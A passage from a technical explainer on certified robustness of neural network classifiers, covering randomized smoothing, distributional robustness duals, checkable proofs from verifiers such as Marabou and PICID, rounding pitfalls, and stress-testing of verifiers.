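They also use the dual to look for noise that works better than Gaussian noise. In high dimensions, nearly every Gaussian noise vector has a length close to $\sigma\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of pixel values. For a 224 by 224 colour image and $\sigma = 0.25$, that is about 97, roughly 200 times the commonly reported radius of 0.5. Noise concentrated nearer the original image should leave $f$ more accurate. On ImageNet, this noise certified one or two percentage points more images than Gaussian noise at every radius tested.

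A more general dual, from *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences* (2020), needs only a bound on how different the two clouds are. This difference is measured by an f-divergence, the best-known example being the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The attacker may then choose any distribution within the bound, which *CRFL* (2021) describes as a problem that convex optimisation can solve efficiently. Knowing less about the attack makes the certificate weaker. Two Gaussian clouds a distance $r$ apart have a Kullback–Leibler divergence of $r^2/2\sigma^2$. If only this divergence is used, the certified radius for $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$ is 0.51 instead of 0.64.

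The general form is useful when the attack is more complicated than a shifted image. *CRFL* adds noise to a model's weights to defend against participants who plant a backdoor during shared training. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) argues that Neyman–Pearson tests require a laborious new derivation by hand for every change to the noise or the threat model. The paper instead uses the f-divergence dual to construct the certification conditions automatically from separate parts.

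### Counting the votes

Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network, so the certificate uses a lower confidence bound on it. Cohen and colleagues take 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the winning class, then 100,000 fresh ones to estimate its share. They allow a 0.1% chance that the procedure returns a radius at which $g$ isn't robust.

If class A wins 900 of 1,000 votes, the bound on $p$ is about 0.87 and the certified radius for $\sigma = 0.5$ falls from 0.64 to 0.56. With 90,000 of 100,000 votes, the radius is 0.63. Even if all 100,000 votes agree, we can conclude only that $p$ is at least 0.99993, so the certified radius can't exceed $3.8\sigma$.

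Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds in 2019. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) reports 53 seconds with 10,000 samples. Ordinary predictions need far fewer votes. With 100, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. An attacker can also force it to abstain by moving an image almost to the edge of the certified ball.

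*LipNeXt* (2026), which develops networks with deterministic guarantees, argues that even an error rate of 0.1% makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses. Its further claim that reducing this rate would take many more samples seems overstated. When all the votes agree, doubling the number of samples cuts the error rate from one in a thousand to one in a million at the same radius. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy was not very sensitive to the allowed error rate, though the guarantee remains statistical however small that rate is.

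Another way to save time is to avoid sampling. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) passes the noise through a locally linearised version of the model, which makes certification nearly ten times faster. On CIFAR-10, with the sum of absolute changes limited to 3, it reports a certified accuracy of 81.0%, against 29.2% for the best earlier method in its comparison. But the linearised model only approximates the real votes, so unless the calculation bounds the approximation error, its $p$ may be too high and the radius may not hold for the real network.

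### A model that can see through noise

The certificate belongs to $g$, and the original network $f$ may still be easy to fool. For $g$ to be accurate, $f$ has to recognise very noisy images, which ordinary training doesn't prepare it for. Cohen and colleagues trained on noisy images. Their ImageNet results show what the noise costs:

| Euclidean radius | Accuracy on clean images | Certified accuracy of the same model | Best $\sigma$ |
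|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

For scale, a radius of 1.0 lets an attacker change one pixel by all 255 levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

These were the first strong certified results on full-size ImageNet photographs. On smaller images, smoothing with the same small residual network beat a published model trained on a dual bound at all but the smallest radii. Cohen and colleagues say this is because dual training restricts a network so heavily that many of its weights become zero.

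One can also remove the noise before classifying. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) put a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, in front of an off-the-shelf classifier. The theorem makes no assumptions about $f$, so the two networks together count as the base classifier and the proof doesn't change. Without any further training, Carlini and colleagues certified 71% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5, 14 points above the previous best by any method.

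The diffusion model predicts the noise in one step and subtracts it. Any error in that prediction stays in the image, so the classifier receives images slightly different from those it was trained on. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) search for noise that makes this error as harmful as possible and train the classifier on the resulting images. They report the highest certified accuracy so far against Euclidean attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Their search is a heuristic, like the attack in adversarial training, but a poor search can't invalidate the certificate, which depends only on the final votes.

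### Why the maximum norm is harder

The usual threat model for images is a box, which allows each pixel value to change by up to $\varepsilon$. The box's corners are at a Euclidean distance of $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ from its centre. Zhang and colleagues prove that with Gaussian noise, which is spherically symmetric, certifying the box is exactly as hard as certifying the whole ball through its corners.

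A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so covering changes of up to 8/255 in each value requires a Euclidean radius of 1.74. A 224 by 224 colour image requires a radius of 12.2, about four times the radius at which the ImageNet models in the table certified 12% of images.

Zhang and colleagues designed noise that extends further towards the corners. On CIFAR-10, it raised certified accuracy from 25% to 32% at 8/255 and from 58% to 60% at 2/255. These 2020 results are below the 40% and 66% that the best networks in the last section reached with deterministic proofs. Neither kind of noise gave a useful result on ImageNet.

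### Moving the whole distribution

The second construction gives the attacker a budget $\rho$ for the whole dataset. Let $P$ be the data distribution. Moving an input from $z_0$ to $z$, with its label unchanged, has transport cost $c(z, z_0) = \tfrac12\|z-z_0\|_2^2$. The Wasserstein cost $W_c(Q,P)$ is the lowest average transport cost of turning $P$ into another distribution $Q$, and the attacker may choose any $Q$ with $W_c(Q,P) \le \rho$. Choosing how much probability to move from each $z_0$ to each $z$ is a linear problem for any network.

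Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, base their method on its dual:

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_c(Q,P)\le\rho} \mathbb E_Q\big[L(\theta, z)\big] = \inf_{\gamma\ge0}\Big\{\gamma\rho + \mathbb E_P\big[\phi_\gamma(z_0)\big]\Big\}, \qquad \phi_\gamma(z_0) = \sup_z\big\{L(\theta,z) - \gamma\, c(z,z_0)\big\}.$$

The multiplier $\gamma$ sets the penalty on movement, and $\phi_\gamma(z_0)$ is the highest loss the attacker can cause from $z_0$ after subtracting that penalty. Weak duality follows from this definition. The loss at any $z$ is at most $\phi_\gamma(z_0) + \gamma c(z,z_0)$, and $c(z,z_0)$ averages at most $\rho$ over the attacker's moves, so the average loss is at most $\mathbb E_P[\phi_\gamma] + \gamma\rho$ for any $\gamma \ge 0$.

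Computing $\phi_\gamma$ still requires maximising over inputs, and for a deep network the guarantee usually fails at this step. A large enough $\gamma$ prevents this if the loss is smooth. Suppose the slope of the loss changes at a rate of at most $\Lambda$ as the input moves. Subtracting $\gamma c$ adds downward curvature $\gamma$, so for $\gamma > \Lambda$ the objective is concave with a single peak, which gradient ascent finds.

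For example, put all the data at 0 and let the loss be $x + \tfrac12x^2$, so that $\Lambda = 1$. With a budget of $\rho = \tfrac12$, the attacker can move every point by 1. For $\gamma = 2$, the objective is $x - \tfrac12x^2$, which has a maximum of $\tfrac12$ at $x = 1$. The bound is $2\times\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 = 1.5$, which equals the loss at $x = 1$. Setting $\gamma = 3$ gives a looser bound of 1.75. At $\gamma = 1$, the attacker's net gain has no limit, so the bound is infinite.

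Concavity also gives an upper bound on the true peak when the search stops early, which an ordinary attack does not. The peak can exceed the value reached by at most the squared slope at that point divided by $2(\gamma-\Lambda)$. If the ascent for $\gamma = 2$ stops at $x = 0.9$, the value is 0.495 and the slope is 0.1, so the peak is at most $0.495 + 0.005 = 0.5$.

### What the Wasserstein certificate covers

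For a test set of $n$ images, the certificate is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \max_{c(z,z_i)\le\rho} L(\theta,z) \;\le\; \sup_{Q:\,W_c(Q,\hat P)\le\rho}\mathbb E_Q\big[L(\theta,z)\big] \;\le\; \gamma\rho + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_\gamma(z_i),$$

where $\hat P$ gives each test image equal weight. The left side is the average worst-case loss when the attacker has the same budget for every image. The middle is at least as large, because the attacker may save on some images and spend more on others. With 10,000 images, the attacker could spend everything on one of them and move it 100 times as far as an equal split would allow.

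As before, dividing the cross-entropy bound by $\log 2$ limits the share of images that the model can misclassify after any such shift, but it doesn't show which predictions are safe. To certify the prediction for one image, we would have to apply the inequality to that image alone and get a bound below $\log 2$.

Sinha and colleagues also prove a version for the population the data came from, which adds a term for sampling error that grows with the model's complexity. They leave this term out of their plots and acknowledge that it may be too large for security-critical use.

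### Bends and low prices

The argument fails for ReLU networks because their slope can jump. Take the loss $\max(0, x-0.1)$, with the data at 0 and $\gamma = 4$. The slope is zero at the clean input, so an ascent that starts there, as in Sinha and colleagues' method, stops immediately and returns $\phi_\gamma = 0$. But at $x = 0.25$ the loss is 0.15 and the penalty is 0.125, so the true $\phi_\gamma$ is at least 0.025.

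With a budget of 0.03125, just enough to move every point to 0.25, the false certificate would bound the average loss at 0.125, but the attacker can raise it to 0.15. A higher penalty on moving points shrinks the region around the bend where the certificate can fail, but never removes it. Sinha and colleagues prove that the inner problem is NP-hard for ReLU networks and recommend smooth activations instead.

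A small penalty $\gamma$ causes the same problem in smooth networks. On MNIST, Sinha and colleagues trained a smooth network with a penalty for which the inner problem was concave for 98% of the training images. When they halved the penalty to defend against larger attacks, concavity failed for more than 10% of the data. They say the method then becomes a heuristic like the others. Even 98% isn't enough for a proof covering the whole training set, because underestimating $\phi_\gamma$ for a few images can make the average too low. They suggest checking concavity by computing the curvature at each training image, but this doesn't establish concavity at every point the attacker could reach.

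Using the distance moved as the transport cost, rather than half its square, avoids the inner search if the loss never rises faster than $K$ per unit of distance. With a penalty of $\gamma = K$ per unit, moving an input never raises the loss by more than the penalty, so $\phi_\gamma$ equals the original loss, and the average loss after the shift is at most the original average plus $K\rho$. *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) uses this bound for ReLU networks, which have a finite $K$ despite their bends. But the bound is only as good as the proven value of $K$, and Cohen and colleagues describe such bounds as very loose for expressive networks.

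*Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) combines the two constructions. Averaging over Gaussian noise smooths any network. If the loss is the share of votes for wrong classes, its slope changes at a rate of at most $0.484/\sigma^2$, whatever the base classifier. With $\sigma = 0.5$, any dual multiplier above 1.94 therefore makes the inner problem concave, even for a ReLU network, although the vote shares still have to be estimated by sampling.

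## Can the certificate itself be trusted?

When a verifier finds that a network is vulnerable, it can output the perturbation that fools the network, and anyone can confirm the error by running the network on the perturbed input. When a verifier reports that a network is robust, users often have to trust the result, even though it comes from a large program that performs millions of rounded calculations. Duality makes such results easier to check because the multipliers behind a bound are a proof. A proof checker, which is a much smaller program, can verify them without repeating the search that found them.

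### Checking one leaf

Take the one-input network that the linear program could not certify until we split it into two cases:

$$m(x) = 0.2 + \max(0, x) - \max(0, x-0.5), \qquad -1 \le x \le 1.$$

We write the proof for a checker by supposing that some input has a margin of zero or less and deriving a contradiction in two cases, $x \ge 0$ and $x \le 0$. The proof is a tree with one split and a leaf for each case. Each leaf holds a Farkas vector, a list of multipliers that combine the constraints into a false statement.

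With $h_1$ and $h_2$ for the outputs of the two hidden units, the leaf for $x \ge 0$ combines four constraints:

| Constraint | Where it comes from | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| $0.2 + h_1 - h_2 \le 0$ | The supposed attack | 1 |
| $x - h_1 \le 0$ | First unit | 1 |
| $h_2 - x/2 \le 0$ | Second unit | 1 |
| $-x \le 0$ | The split | ½ |

Multiplying and adding cancels every variable and leaves the contradiction $0.2 \le 0$. If $x \le 0$, both units output zero, and adding $0.2 + h_1 - h_2 \le 0$, $-h_1 \le 0$ and $h_2 \le 0$ gives the same contradiction.

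The checker confirms that the two cases cover every $x$, that each constraint holds in its case, and that the weighted sum is false. The constraint on the second unit needs its own short proof because it depends on the range of that unit's input. The checker doesn't have to solve any linear program or decide which unit to split, but its work grows with the size of the tree.

The multipliers don't have to be exact. If the verifier had stored 0.6 instead of ½, the sum would be $0.2 - 0.1x \le 0$. Since $x$ is at most 1, the left side is at least 0.1, so there is still a contradiction. But a small rounding error in the final sum can turn a true statement such as $-10^{-9} \le 0$ into an apparent contradiction, so the checker has to compute that sum reliably.

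### Proofs from Marabou

In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), Isac, Barrett and colleagues added proof production to Marabou, a verifier that combines case splitting with the simplex method for linear programs. They knew of no earlier neural network verifier that could prove its "no counterexample" answers.

Marabou stores a problem as equations together with a lower and an upper limit for each variable, so a leaf needs multipliers only for the equations. In one of the paper's examples, the weighted equations add up to

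$$-2x_1 + 2x_2 - b_2 = 0, \qquad x_1 \ge 2,\quad x_2 \le 1,\quad b_2 \ge 0.$$

The left side is at most $-4 + 2 - 0 = -2$, so it can't be zero and the case is empty.

A real run may tighten the limits thousands of times, and storing a separate proof for each change would take too much memory. Marabou instead keeps one vector for each current limit, showing how to derive it from the original limits, and overwrites that vector whenever the limit improves. Some steps use the ReLU itself, so no weighted sum of equations can justify them. For example, if a unit's output is at most 5, then so is its input. The proof records such steps as lemmas, and the checker accepts a lemma only if it follows a rule on a fixed list.

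The researchers tested the method on 180 queries about the ACAS Xu aircraft networks. Marabou found no counterexample for 113 of them, and the resulting proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves, or about 13,000 per query. The checker rejected only 77 leaves, but they were spread over 16 queries, so 97 of the 113 proofs passed in full. A general-purpose logic solver called cvc5 then took under 20 seconds per rejected leaf to confirm that Marabou's answer was right, even though its proof was not.

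Producing the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them usually took less time than solving the queries. The full slowdown is larger than 5.7%, because the researchers had to turn off the parts of Marabou that couldn't yet produce proofs. The proofs also don't cover preprocessing, which simplifies the problem before the search begins, so a mistake there could lead to a valid proof about a different problem from the original.

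### A checker with exact arithmetic

Marabou's own checker is a C++ program that uses rounded arithmetic, so it could be wrong too. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) rewrote it in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. The new checker uses exact arithmetic, and Imandra can prove theorems about the code that runs.

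The central theorem is that if the weighted sum is a contradiction, the constraints have no solution. This is the easy direction of Farkas's lemma, and it is all a checker needs because the verifier has already supplied the vector. The researchers also proved that the two cases of a ReLU split cover all possibilities and that Marabou's eight lemma rules are sound. They did not prove that the whole program accepts only correct certificates, which they left to future work.

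Both checkers accepted all 90 proofs for queries from a robot navigation problem, but the Imandra checker, which uses exact arithmetic, was much slower. It averaged about 106 seconds per proof, compared with about 0.05 seconds for the C++ checker. Marabou had taken about 0.92 seconds to solve each query and write the proof, so the Imandra checker needed more than a hundred times as long to check a proof as Marabou needed to produce it. Desmartin and colleagues blame much of the slowdown on data structures that they chose to make the theorems easier to prove.

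### Removing what a proof doesn't need

Marabou records lemmas as it runs, before it is clear whether the proof will need them. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, remove the unneeded ones by working backwards. A leaf's Farkas vector shows which limits the contradiction uses, and those limits can be traced to particular lemmas, which may depend on earlier lemmas. Any lemma not reached this way can be removed.

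A second step uses the slack in the contradiction to remove lemmas that aren't needed. Suppose a weighted sum that must equal zero is shown to be at most −2, and one lemma lowers that bound by 1. Without the lemma, the sum is at most −1, which is still a contradiction.

Across six benchmarks, the best method cut the average proof size by 37% to 82% and checking time by about 30% to 88%. It usually added 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time. On ACAS Xu, the average proof fell from about 302,000 vectors to 53,000, and the average checking time from 66 seconds to 8.

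Smaller proofs also let Marabou finish more problems. The original version exceeded its 16 gigabytes of memory on 57 of the 180 ACAS Xu queries. Removing only the unused lemmas prevented all of these failures and raised the number of queries proved safe from 82 to 107, though 29 others then ran out of time.

### Which verifiers produce proofs today

Few verifiers produce checkable proofs. In *PICID*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) name two earlier verifiers that do so for ordinary ReLU networks, Marabou and NeuralSAT, and add a third. PICID combines Marabou with a solver for logical formulas and writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format. An independent program called Carcara can check these proofs with exact arithmetic, though nobody has formally verified Carcara itself.

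PICID also uses the proofs to speed up its search. If a leaf lies below ten splits but its contradiction depends on only two of them, the same contradiction rules out every other case that shares those two. On problems with no counterexample, PICID was 2.3 to 5 times as fast as a version of Marabou that writes Alethe proofs.

The ACAS Xu results show the trade-off between speed and evidence:

| | PICID, run in parallel | NeuralSAT |
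|---|---|---|
| Queries reported safe | 110 | 135 |
| Proofs that passed | 98 | 58 |
| Proofs with gaps | 1 | 0 |
| Checker ran out of time or memory | 11 | 22 |
| No proof produced | 0 | 55 |
| Average time to solve | 618 seconds | 76 seconds |
| Average time to check | 1,014 seconds | 2,816 seconds |

NeuralSAT's proofs leave out more detail, so its checker has to call an optimisation solver repeatedly. That solver uses rounded arithmetic, which weakens the guarantee. The comparison may be a little unfair to NeuralSAT, since the researchers had technical trouble producing its proofs and succeeded on only one of the four benchmarks.

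Carcara accepted more than 99% of the PICID proofs that it had enough time and memory to finish checking. A proof can also help locate an error. On one query about a control system, PICID reported that there was no counterexample, but Marabou found one. PICID's proof contained gaps, which mark steps it could not justify, and these gaps showed in which cases the error may have arisen.

α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP in 2025 and 2026, isn't among the proof-producing verifiers that Isac and colleagues name. They say that PICID can't match the leading verifiers because it leaves out their fast bounding methods, which are intrinsically complex to prove. In principle, another program could take α,β-CROWN's multipliers and recompute every bound, but it would also have to recompute the ranges of the hidden units in every case. For now, users mostly have to trust the software that settles the hardest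 problems.

A more ambitious alternative is to prove the verifier itself correct, which would make separate proofs unnecessary. The PICID paper mentions one such program, the Rocq-NN-Roll prover, but it handles only networks with a few neurons.

### Rounding in the deployed network

Even a proof that passes an exact checker is about a network that computes with exact numbers. The network in use rounds after nearly every operation. Suppose that for some input the margin is the sum

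$$16{,}777{,}216 + 1 - 16{,}777{,}216 - 0.5.$$

The exact answer is 0.5, so the prediction is correct. But 32-bit floating-point arithmetic can't represent 16,777,217 and rounds it to 16,777,216. If the computer adds from left to right, it gets −0.5 and the prediction is wrong. It gets 0.5 if it cancels the two large numbers first. The same weights can therefore give different predictions on different hardware or software.

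Ordinary networks rarely contain numbers like these, but someone who wants to deceive a verifier can insert them. In 2021 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard, and separately Dániel Zombori and colleagues, showed that an adversary can exploit numerical imprecision to invalidate a verifier's guarantee. This matters most when whoever supplies the network has a reason to cheat.

One remedy is to require a proven margin larger than any change rounding can cause. If rounding can change the deployed network's margin by at most 0.001 anywhere in the ball, a proven margin of 0.002 is enough, but 0.0005 isn't. Compressing the weights to fewer bits, or training the network further, produces a different network that needs a new certificate.

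### Testing verifiers on problems with known answers

Most benchmarks don't include the correct answers. When verifiers disagree because of numerical tolerances, VNN-COMP uses a majority vote, and when no verifier finds a counterexample, it treats the instance as robust. A mistake shared by several verifiers could therefore go unnoticed.

Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, design networks that are known to be robust by construction. One of their nine constructions uses pairs of units with inputs such as $0.1 + t$ and $0.1 - t$, for $t$ between −1 and 1. The two inputs add up to 0.2, so at least one unit outputs 0.1 or more. The network's margin is the larger output in each pair, minimised over all pairs, so it is at least 0.1. Interval arithmetic treats the units separately and allows both to output zero, so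 a problem that a person can solve in one line is hard for a verifier.

Another construction uses an exact solver to find the smallest perturbation that changes a small network's prediction, then sets the radius just below that size. Others use convolutional networks that shrink any perturbation layer by layer, or attention modules (the building blocks of language models) whose output provably can't move far enough to change the prediction.

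The researchers ran five verifiers on 225 such instances, all meant to be robust, with ten minutes for each:

| Verifier | Robust (correct) | Not robust (false) | No answer in time | Error or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

Troxell and colleagues attribute many of the eight false answers to numerical tolerances. For example, some verifiers reported a counterexample when the radius was 99.9% of the smallest radius that fools the network. Such errors are the less dangerous kind, because a user can test the supposed counterexample on the network.

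"Provably robust" is too strong a label for 22 of the instances, which use polynomial activations. For these, the researchers searched each ball for a point on the decision boundary from 50 random starting points and kept the instance if they found none. A failed search does not prove that no such point exists. The labels from the exact solver are better supported, but they also depend on numerical software, which matters when the radius is so close to the limit.

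If every test instance is robust, the tests can't expose a verifier that wrongly reports "robust". The researchers also tried radii slightly too large, where a counterexample must exist, and found a serious bug in an open-source verifier that they don't name. One routine checked the rival classes in turn but returned only the result for the last one. If an attacker could turn a 3 into a 5 but not into a 9, and the routine checked 9 last, it could report that no attack existed. The developers have since fixed the bug. A proof checker would also have caught it, because the proof would have lacked a valid contradiction for class 5.

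### What a correct certificate leaves out

Even if the proof is valid, the checker is sound and rounding error is controlled, the certificate covers only one network, one input, one label and one set of perturbations.

For inputs that nobody has checked, the evidence is statistical. If a verifier certifies 66% of 10,000 randomly chosen test images, it would also certify about 66% of new images from the same source, give or take one percentage point. This estimate can't identify which ones, and it may be wrong for images from a different camera or hospital.

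Some harmless-looking changes lie far outside the usual threat models. Moving a handwritten digit one pixel to the side turns some black pixels almost white, a change of nearly the full intensity scale and about ten times the 0.1 that an MNIST certificate often allows.

A certificate also relies on the label being right for every image in the ball. If someone has labelled a 4 as a 9 and the network predicts 9, the verifier can prove that it does so throughout the ball, and the image counts towards certified accuracy. In a large enough ball, even a correct label no longer fits every image. At a radius of 0.5, the ball includes the uniform grey image, so a network with a certificate for a picture of a 7 provably classifies a blank grey square as a 7.
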